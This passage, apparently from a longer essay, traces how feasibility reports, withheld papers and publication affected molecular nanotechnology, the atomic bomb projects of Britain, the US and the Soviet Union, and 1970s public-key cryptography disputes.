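Hundreds of Houston schoolchildren had written essays about nanotechnology, and nearly half of the 30 that Smalley read assumed that self-copying robots were possible. In his last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." According to Baum, Smalley also believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for the whole field.

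### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a manufacturing method. This was not quite Drexler's idea, because in self-assembly molecules arrange themselves, as they do when water freezes. The National Research Council committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, and chose to look at more ambitious systems too.

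The committee did not identify a specific error in Drexler's calculations. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it with tools that did not exist yet. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. It said the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan, and recommended funding people who could test the key ideas by experiment.

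Drexler and others soon produced something closer to a plan. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), subtitled "A Technology Roadmap", came out of workshops at three US national laboratories. Battelle is a large research organisation, and Drexler had co-founded Foresight. The contributors set out three stages:

1. Improve existing methods, such as folding DNA into shapes and moving atoms with microscope probes.
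2. Build artificial molecular machines that work in liquid.
3. Build dry, factory-like systems that can make large products.

The nanotechnology roadmap concludes that this path leads to "revolutionary capabilities" and calls for government and charitable money. It is modeled on the chip industry's roadmap, but admits that it cannot match it because the field is at such an early stage. The executive summary promises cancer treatments, better solar cells and faster computers, but leaves out runaway replication. The brain emulation roadmap, another long-range design study published a year later, leaves out ethics.

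A little funding followed the roadmap. In October 2008, eight months after its official release, the US defence research agency DARPA and a Texas state fund gave $9.7 million to a group led by Zyvex, according to Nanowerk's *DARPA and technology fund award $9.7 million grant* (2008). Zyvex had helped to pay for the roadmap and supplied one of its editors. The Department of Energy's 2016 call for proposals has a clearer connection. Zyvex Labs credits the call to David Forrest, a manager at the department who had worked hard to make the case for it and had also contributed papers to the roadmap. The department went on to fund five coordinated projects, and Owen (2019) describes one at Zyvex that aimed to place single atoms in silicon. But Forrest already belonged to the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing when the roadmap came out, so the roadmap can't have been what won him over.

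### Where the technology stands in 2026

The largest known investment in the idea came from the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes. It set up CBN Nano Technologies in 2017, hoping among other things to make security features that nobody could forge. The Government of Canada contributed 40 million Canadian dollars to the 220 million dollar project, according to its announcement, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), and the company paid the rest. The company's chief counsel, Gordon McKechnie, told Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, that people had discussed the possibility since the 1950s but "no one has been prepared to throw the money at it".

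A scanning tunnelling microscope senses a surface with a very fine tip, and the company's first problem was that researchers often don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of that tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed this setup. Their probe ends in a flat piece of silicon, and tall molecules stand on the surface facing it. Each molecule works as both a tip and a tool. The researchers remove its protective iodine atom, line the molecule up with a target on the probe, switch off the voltage, push the two together and pull them apart. In 27 of 28 trials, this removed the single hydrogen atom they were aiming at.

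By May 2026 the team could add atoms as well. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed carbon atoms in pairs, drew an X with nine pairs, and added pairs on top of other pairs to make four-carbon chains. Between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the step.

These experiments answer much of Smalley's objection. They used no fingers, enzymes or water, and mechanical motion produced the intended reaction most of the time. Smalley had some reason to worry about how easily such reactions go wrong. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed the same kind of molecule against bare silicon. They added carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. But experimenters could choose conditions that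 favoured the intended reaction, as Drexler had said. Cowie's team got its high success rates by preparing the surface first. Blue's team redesigned the molecule, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Few reactions are reliable so far, but the number is growing.

A factory is still very far off. Almost all of this work was done at 4 degrees above absolute zero, although the silicon removal also worked at 77 degrees. If each step succeeds 93% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a nine-step sequence has about an even chance of being perfect, and a 100-step sequence has about one chance in a thousand. Drexler's factory would make a kilogram of product in three hours, and a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. Automation may help with the slowest parts. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build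 Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

### Why progress was slow

Technical difficulty is the best-supported explanation. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard, and estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. The Canadian project planned a budget of roughly that size, and nine years after the company was founded, its showpiece is an X made of 18 atoms. The 2007 roadmap called for reproducible, atomically precise microscope tips. The inverted microscope, which gets around the problem of making them, came 18 years later.

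Still, somebody could have started sooner. Drexler says a lack of agreement about feasibility held the work back. The Canadian results give this some support, since a determined company got further than anyone had in the previous 25 years. But nobody knows how much the same money would have achieved with 1990s instruments.

The evidence fits neglect of Drexler's goal better than it fits the charge that established researchers redirected the funds. Those researchers did shape the national programme around their own fields, and 16 years passed before an agency offered money for Drexler's goal by name. But the agencies had been planning around existing research since the mid-1990s, so there was probably never any money set aside for molecular factories to redirect. Jones also points out that ordinary nanoscience has tested many of the ideas in *Nanosystems*, even though its funders were not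 trying to build Drexler's machines.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that the warnings scared off funders, though Smalley plainly feared they would. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read warning about nanotechnology in April 2000, the year the national initiative began, but the initiative's budget kept growing. Sun later helped pay for the 2007 roadmap. The warnings may have hurt the field indirectly, by giving scientists like Smalley a reason to tell the public that the machines were impossible. That would also have weakened Drexler's argument about disarmament, because a government has little reason to race to build a machine that its leading chemists say cannot work.

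## The atomic bomb: withheld papers, a secret feasibility report and a published history

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, whereas nobody has built Drexler's molecular factory. The scientists and officials involved published some findings, withheld others, sent governments secret assessments of whether a bomb could work, and released an official history within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki. Many of their letters are now public, along with Soviet decrees and accounts of what Soviet spies passed on, so historians can often tell who read a document and what they did next.

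The atomic bomb relies on nuclear fission. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus, which releases energy. If each split also releases enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. In January 1939, physicists did not know whether fission released enough neutrons for this.

### Szilard's attempt at silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, years before anyone knew about fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and were right about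 the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy distasteful.

The discovery of fission made the proposal more urgent. Szilard, by then in New York, took it to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

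In early February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He suggested that physicists might need to keep their results out of print, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published a note in Nature showing that fission releases neutrons. Only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, but the Paris group believed that laboratories everywhere were trying to get the same result.

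The Columbia physicists finished writing up their own results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal Physical Review to hold the papers. When he heard about the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

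Szilard and his friends then sent Paris a better plan. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date protected their claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted it would work. The main thing missing was French agreement.

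They refused, for several reasons that Weart draws mostly from their later recollections. Joliot believed in open science. His group thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power would come much sooner. If someone else published first, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would stick to an unprecedented pact, especially one whose only known backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing. They doubted, too, that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. In addition, an American news release had wrongly stated that a group in Washington had already announced the result Joliot's group had found.

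Most of these reasons depended on what the French expected others to do. The French might have accepted the plan if they had known how few competitors they had and how many laboratories had already agreed.

On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and started experimenting with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Weart thinks the French work may also have prompted letters from Soviet physicists to their Academy of Sciences. Officially supported research followed in Britain and Germany.

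This is unusually good evidence of a recruiting effect, because the readers acted within weeks and left letters explaining why. It is less clear how much time the paper saved them. Columbia had similar results ready to print, so a French delay would have mattered only if everyone had kept to the pact. They might not have had to keep to it for long, because war broke out less than five months later and scientists in Britain, France and Germany then stopped publishing on fission.

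### The fuller silence of 1940

The United States was still neutral, and American journals kept printing fission papers. Szilard withheld one of his own, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The government committee on uranium research rarely met and did nothing about secrecy. An admiral who attended one meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

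Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it a suitable moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily and sustain the chain reaction. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later got their own measurement wrong and abandoned carbon for heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

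That is possible, but Germany had other reasons for falling behind. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes one in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In 1942 the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money a bomb would take. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious. The carbon figure would probably have helped Germany build a reactor sooner, but building a bomb would also have required a government willing to pay for it.

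Some relevant research was still published despite the voluntary silence. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element, later named plutonium, suitable for chain reactions. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. A few weeks later the Physical Review printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not realized that their work was related to fission.

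Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then succeeded where Szilard had failed. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and on his own initiative he wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary scheme. A committee would read every fission paper before publication and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them all eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

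Breit's plan was much like the one the French had rejected, but he could draw on the standing of a national academy and needed to persuade only the editors of American journals. His timing was also better, since France was collapsing as he wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

### Flerov's letter to Stalin

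Withholding papers also revealed that there was something to hide. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he kept looking for uranium research while serving in the air force and saw that articles about it had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb. The lack of interest in his own discovery may have been another clue. The bookseller Ptak quotes a passage from a history by Herbert York in which Igor Golovin, who assisted the head of the Soviet bomb project, says that the "complete lack of any American response" had helped convince the Soviets.

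In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. The evidence that his letter changed Soviet policy, and so that censorship backfired, is thin. Nobody is sure that Stalin saw it. The reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter would have been enough by itself, and notes that Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the bomb and information about German work.

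On 28 September 1942, five months after the letter, the State Committee of Defence (1942) ordered the Soviet Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Stalin's first step towards a bomb was therefore to order a feasibility study. Holloway estimates that the project that followed employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. At most, Flerov helped start a modest research programme that Stalin already had other reasons to approve.

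Soviet physicists had already got the idea of a bomb from earlier, published papers, so they did not need the missing ones to think of it. In February 1941, Maslov urged the defence minister to begin military work on atomic energy and cited recent research, most of it published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Soviet researchers also learned about the progress of the American and German programmes from a 1940 New York Times story, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's book.

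Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two physicists in Leningrad, went further in 1941. They estimated that a bomb would take kilograms of the right kind of uranium instead of tons. They used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, on calculating how much material a fast chain reaction would need. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Germany invaded before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their estimate, and most Soviet nuclear research stopped.

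### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report

Peierls used the same paper with much greater effect. In early 1940 Otto Frisch, a fellow refugee at the University of Birmingham, asked him what would happen if somebody had a large piece of pure uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily and makes up less than one per cent of the natural metal. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, explains that the two men put rough numbers into Peierls's formula and got a critical mass of about a pound. This was far too low, because they had overestimated how easily uranium-235 splits, but their main conclusion, that an aircraft could carry a bomb, was correct.

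*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) set this out for the British government and briefly discussed what should follow. Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea, but the theory was in print, so a German might have. They reasoned that no shelter would protect people from the bomb and that the best reply would be the threat to use a similar one. They therefore recommended starting production as soon as possible, even if Britain did not intend to attack with the bomb, and noted that the likely number of civilian deaths might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. The rivalry effect arose here without evidence of a rival, because German physicists could read the same journals.

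They also asked the government to keep the memorandum secret. They wrote that a rumour linking uranium separation to a bomb "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". Bostrom calls this risk an idea hazard.

The memorandum led the government to set up a group of senior physicists under the code name MAUD. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not join it, though they served as consultants. By July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) had produced a report that closely fits the definition of a feasibility roadmap. The members wrote that they had started "with more skepticism than belief" but now considered a bomb practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. They recommended a method for separating the uranium, estimated that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of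 1943. They also listed the remaining obstacles, including that scientific staff were scarce and that the main principle could not be tested on a small scale.

The committee recommended giving the work the highest priority. It argued that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon unless everyone disarmed. Brown points out in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the report treated the bomb simply as a new weapon and did not discuss deterrence, which Frisch and Peierls had. By September 1941 Winston Churchill and the military chiefs had accepted the recommendation, making Britain the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb.

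Britain could not carry out the decision. A year later it had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge told Churchill that full-scale construction was out of the question in wartime.

### Why the report persuaded Washington

The MAUD report had its largest effect in the United States. In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt had received a letter from Albert Einstein, which Szilard had helped arrange, warning about uranium bombs. The letter led to the committee that did so little about secrecy. According to the MAUD Committee, the Americans were putting most of their effort into nuclear power. On 11 July 1941 a National Academy of Sciences review disappointed Vannevar Bush, who, like James Conant, was one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers.

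A draft of the MAUD report reached Bush and Conant a few days later. Atomic Archive's *Turning the Corner* credits the report's influence to things the earlier appeals had lacked: specific plans for making a bomb, scientists whom both the advisers and Roosevelt respected, and a claim that the bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The report also reminded readers that fission had been discovered in Germany, where part of a major research institute was now working on uranium. Reputation alone can't explain why the report had more influence than Einstein's letter, since Einstein was at least as famous as the British physicists. His letter had raised the possibility of a bomb, and the report added a cost, a date and a method that officials could ask other experts to check.

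American officials did check the British findings. Brown describes Washington's first reaction as ambivalent, and quotes Bush and Conant on the need to examine "whether the whole business should be continued at all". But on 9 October, without waiting for a new American review, Bush briefed Roosevelt on the findings. The president told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production. According to Atomic Archive's *Bush Reports to Roosevelt*, the physicist Arthur Compton's review in November was less optimistic but confirmed the main conclusions. Roosevelt returned the findings with his approval on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

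The MAUD report's effect is hard to separate from the war's. The attack would probably have made the US government take new weapons more seriously even without the report, so the report may have saved only a few months. But the United States tested its first bomb only a month before Japan surrendered, so a delay of that length could have meant that nobody used one in the Second World War.

The report was persuasive even though much of it was wrong. The first bomb was ready more than a year and a half later than the committee predicted. The British estimate for the plant was roughly $20 million, while the whole American project cost about $2 billion, although the two figures cover very different amounts of work. The committee also dismissed plutonium, which the Americans used in the Nagasaki bomb. Its mistakes about time and cost made the project easier to approve. If the committee had correctly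 predicted that a bomb would take four years and cost billions, officials preoccupied with the current war might well have turned it down.

### The same report in Moscow

John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, passed on the MAUD report, which reached Moscow in October 1941, around the time Bush was briefing Roosevelt. Soviet leaders did nothing with it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon that might be ready in two or three years was no help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also distrusted the British spies. According to The Independent, he once told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." Their material was so good that he thought it might be a trap to make the Soviet Union waste its resources.

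The report was more convincing to Igor Kurchatov, a physicist who was about to become scientific head of the new uranium project when Soviet officials showed it to him in late 1942. Holloway says that Kurchatov recognised it as the work of very good physicists and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. But he had little power to act on this. He struggled to recruit people in a country at war, and the project did not speed up much until Beria took charge at the end of 1944.

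Three governments had the same roadmap within a few months of each other. Britain believed it but could not afford to act on it. The Soviet Union also lacked the money, and doubted the report as well. The United States had the money and some confidence in the people who wrote it. The chip industry's roadmaps also influenced readers who already had money and a reason to build. The MAUD report is the clearest example of a feasibility document prompting a government to act, but it was secret and addressed to officials looking for a way to win a war, which makes it very different from a published report on a technology that nobody urgently wants.

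### The Smyth Report

In early 1945 Bush asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist working as a consultant on the bomb project, to write its official history. The US government released the history on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014). Smyth's history described the laboratories and factories that had made the bombs and the basic physics behind them. Princeton University Press published it as a book a month later. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, reports that the first 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication.

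Scientists on the project wanted citizens to know enough to take part in decisions about the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, wanted a clear limit on what anyone could say. Reporters would soon be questioning the thousands of people who had worked on the bomb, and those people needed to know which facts were still secret. Groves's preface to the published history warned that anyone who revealed more could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act. He cared most about protecting technical details and was less concerned about the overall picture, including which methods of producing material for the bomb had worked, because he thought foreign scientists could work that out from the newspapers.

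Critics at the time thought he had this backwards. They argued that a competent team can work out the details once it has started, but that an overall picture of which routes lead to a bomb could save it years of wasted effort. The MAUD report gives this argument some support, since physicists who were among the best in the world wrote it and still dismissed plutonium.

Soviet translators soon produced a careful Russian edition. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who examined it in 1948, found evidence that they had compared different versions of the report. The Army's first printing had included a sentence about an unforeseen problem that nearly stopped the large American reactors from working. Someone reconsidered and cut it from the Princeton edition. The Russian edition seemed to follow the Princeton text, but it included the missing sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at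 least one Soviet specialist had studied the report in great detail.

The deletion may have shown Soviet readers which sentence the Americans regretted publishing. But the translators could have found the sentence anyway, because the British edition of 1945 still contained it. Officials also failed to remove it from a 1947 reprint by the US government's own printing office.

### What the report added to the Soviet bomb

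The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, to the surprise of almost everyone in Washington. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects the American forecasts:

| Forecaster | When | Predicted date of first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
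| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Gordin attributes the gap between these dates and the real one to Groves's misjudgment of Stalin, which is a better explanation than leaks and the Smyth Report. Groves correctly expected a lack of uranium and a ruined economy to be the Soviet project's biggest problems, and his Combined Development Trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. But he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to use terror and forced labour to build a nuclear industry, whatever the harm to the population. The forecasts were also a poor guide to how fast the Soviet project could go. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so from Moscow's point of view the test was two years late.

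The Smyth Report did not start the Soviet crash programme either. The State Defense Committee's decree *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945) set up the programme on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima and only eight days after the report came out. Hiroshima had shown Stalin that the bomb worked and that the Americans would use it. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about 600 times as many as in early 1945, and no document in this history had an effect anywhere near that large.

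Spies supplied much better technical guidance. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before the Smyth Report appeared. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design. Carnegie Quarterly reports estimates that Soviet scientists could have had a bomb ready in 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence, which suggests spying saved roughly one and a half to three years. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had also saved a year on the first Soviet reactor.

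No comparable estimate exists for the Smyth Report. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books says Soviet scientists drew on it, along with secret information, when choosing among methods. But they can't have narrowed their options much, since Holloway says the Soviet project pursued every path, as the Americans had. For Kurchatov and the few colleagues who saw the stolen documents, the report probably added little beyond some reassurance. They worried that the spies' information might be unreliable, and an official American account that agreed with it would have eased that worry.

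The report may have been more useful to people who had not seen the intelligence. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists about it, so he passed it off as his own suggestions and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Managers and engineers could read the published report openly to learn how the parts of a huge industrial project fitted together. It circulated widely. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled reading it in a labour camp and later giving a talk on it to a scientific society that prisoners had formed in a Moscow jail. However, there is no direct evidence that the report saved the project time. The project's worst delays came from shortages of uranium and from trouble with reactors and enrichment plants, which a general history could not fix.

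Without spies, the report might have mattered much more. The estimate of 1951 or 1952 assumes that the Soviet Union had no stolen secrets but could still buy the report, so it cannot show how long the project would have taken without either.

Graham claims the opposite, that the report slowed other countries down. She describes it as an intelligence operation that misled them by concentrating on physics and largely leaving out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that made the bomb so difficult. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, replied in a published letter that everything in the report was accurate and that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Von Hippel's reading fits the Soviet case better. Soviet leaders could compare the report with stolen documents, and they built mines, reactors and factories on an enormous scale, so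 they evidently did not think physics was enough.

More openness might have made the race less bitter, but it probably would not have prevented it. Niels Bohr wanted the Western allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control. Holloway was sympathetic to this idea when he began his research, but he ended up unconvinced. "Even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb," he wrote in a passage that Carnegie Quarterly quotes. But he thinks telling Stalin might have reduced some of the mistrust that followed.

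### How far public information takes a newcomer

Outsiders soon built on the Smyth Report. Shortly after its release, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists who had worked on radar and sonar, but not the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind it. In 1946 they submitted a book based on their notes. Mark Goodman, whose father was the youngest member of the group, wrote in a response to Graham's article that security concerns delayed the book until 1948. Officials also persuaded the group to drop a discussion of one of the project's most sensitive secrets. If his account is right, Groves's critics had a point, because readers given the overall picture had worked out some of the protected details within about a year.

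The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California carried out a more deliberate test from 1964 to 1967, called the Nth Country Experiment after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons. It asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. The laboratory considered their design credible. However, they had the backing of a major laboratory and two decades of published nuclear research to draw on, much more than anyone had in 1945. They also only had to design the bomb on paper, without obtaining the uranium or plutonium.

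Britain's experience shows how much that leaves out. Its scientists wrote the first serious feasibility report, and some of them then worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, so they knew far more than any reader of the Smyth Report. But the British government began its own weapons programme in January 1947 and did not test a bomb until October 1952. No country has built a bomb faster than the Americans did, even though every later programme started out knowing it could be done.

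## Cryptography: from the disputes of the 1970s to estimates for quantum code-breaking

Publishing a new encryption method comes much closer to handing over the technology than publishing the Smyth Report did, because a reader may need only a computer and a programmer to use the method.

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second, linked key that decrypts it. The system relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

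### The American dispute of 1976 to 1981

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in America. According to an internal NSA account cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in a history of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency considered the technique classified, although it accepted that the two researchers had used no secret material.

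In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on cryptography. He warned that the authors could face prosecution under arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters at the journal Science found that he worked for the NSA. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress anything. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

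Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. A list of forbidden topics would have shown outsiders where to look. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but told Hellman informally that if a court disagreed, he could go to jail and the university could not go in his place. That October, Hellman presented two students' work for them because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action.

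The government did act on patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to describe it to anyone except federal agents, and told him he could go to prison for two years if he did. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted the orders within the year.

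By then the ideas had spread too widely to be withdrawn. In August 1977 Scientific American had described RSA, a public-key system invented by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 7,000 people wrote in for the technical report. The NSA had had a chance to object beforehand, because it reviewed the application for the grant that paid for Rivest's work. But according to its internal history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

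Inman first tried to get a law like the one that protects atomic secrets, but found no support in Congress or the Carter administration. He then tried persuasion. A study group set up by the American Council on Education rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary scheme, which began in April 1981. Authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and could appeal the agency's response to a panel of five. Nobody had to submit a paper to the agency or accept a change. Davida, a member of the group, voted against the scheme because he feared it would lead to a compulsory one. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* pointed out that any competent mathematician in the field could do this kind of work.

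Inman kept up the pressure after he moved to the CIA. An old press report, reposted online as *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (1994), quotes him warning scientists that "the tides are moving, and moving fast, toward legislated solutions", which he said would probably be stricter than the voluntary scheme.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. But conditions were unusually favourable. Wallerstein notes that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the subject. The review scheme lasted about a decade, and Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

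The NSA had more success with technical standards. In the 1970s it persuaded IBM to shorten the key of a widely used secret-key encryption standard from 64 bits to 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key would have only 1/256 as many to try.

### What each side predicted

The NSA feared that foreign governments would notice the weaknesses in their codes or adopt new ones that the agency could not break. It also feared that published research would endanger America's own codes. Hellman predicted that businesses would need strong encryption as computers spread, and that without it the country would face "a real economic and privacy threat".

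Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had feared. Foreign users took up the new methods slowly, because for years there was "no demand" outside governments. His account is fairly strong evidence because he was admitting that his own forecast was wrong, although the records of what the NSA could read are mostly secret. Hellman's forecast was more accurate. By 2014 RSA was protecting most encrypted internet traffic, and Inman was worrying about the theft of F-35 fighter designs from poorly protected computers. He said that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available. The US government tried to restrict encryption again in the 1990s through export controls. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes their failure to how easily code crosses borders and to the growth of online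 trade.

Although Hellman had been right and would still have done most of what he did, he was uncomfortable with how he had decided. He recalled thinking less about whether he should publish than about how much influence he would have. Years later he watched a documentary in which atomic bomb scientists explained why they had kept working after Germany's defeat, and he recognised his own habit of choosing first and finding reasons afterwards.

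Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the same idea but kept it secret, which allows a comparison. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible. Clifford Cocks found a method much like RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found one much like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. The British government did not acknowledge their work until 1997.

Secrecy did not stop the Americans from finding the same methods independently within about four years of Cocks. It had much more effect on how the methods were developed and used afterwards. The published version attracted thousands of readers, then companies and standards. No outside researchers worked on the secret version, and it led to no commercial products. Patent secrecy orders seem to have a similar effect. According to Sandberg, they reduced follow-up inventions and commercial use even after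 officials lifted them. However, GCHQ also had less need for the idea than a bank or an online shop would have later, since governments could already deliver keys by courier.

### Shor's algorithm and the American roadmaps

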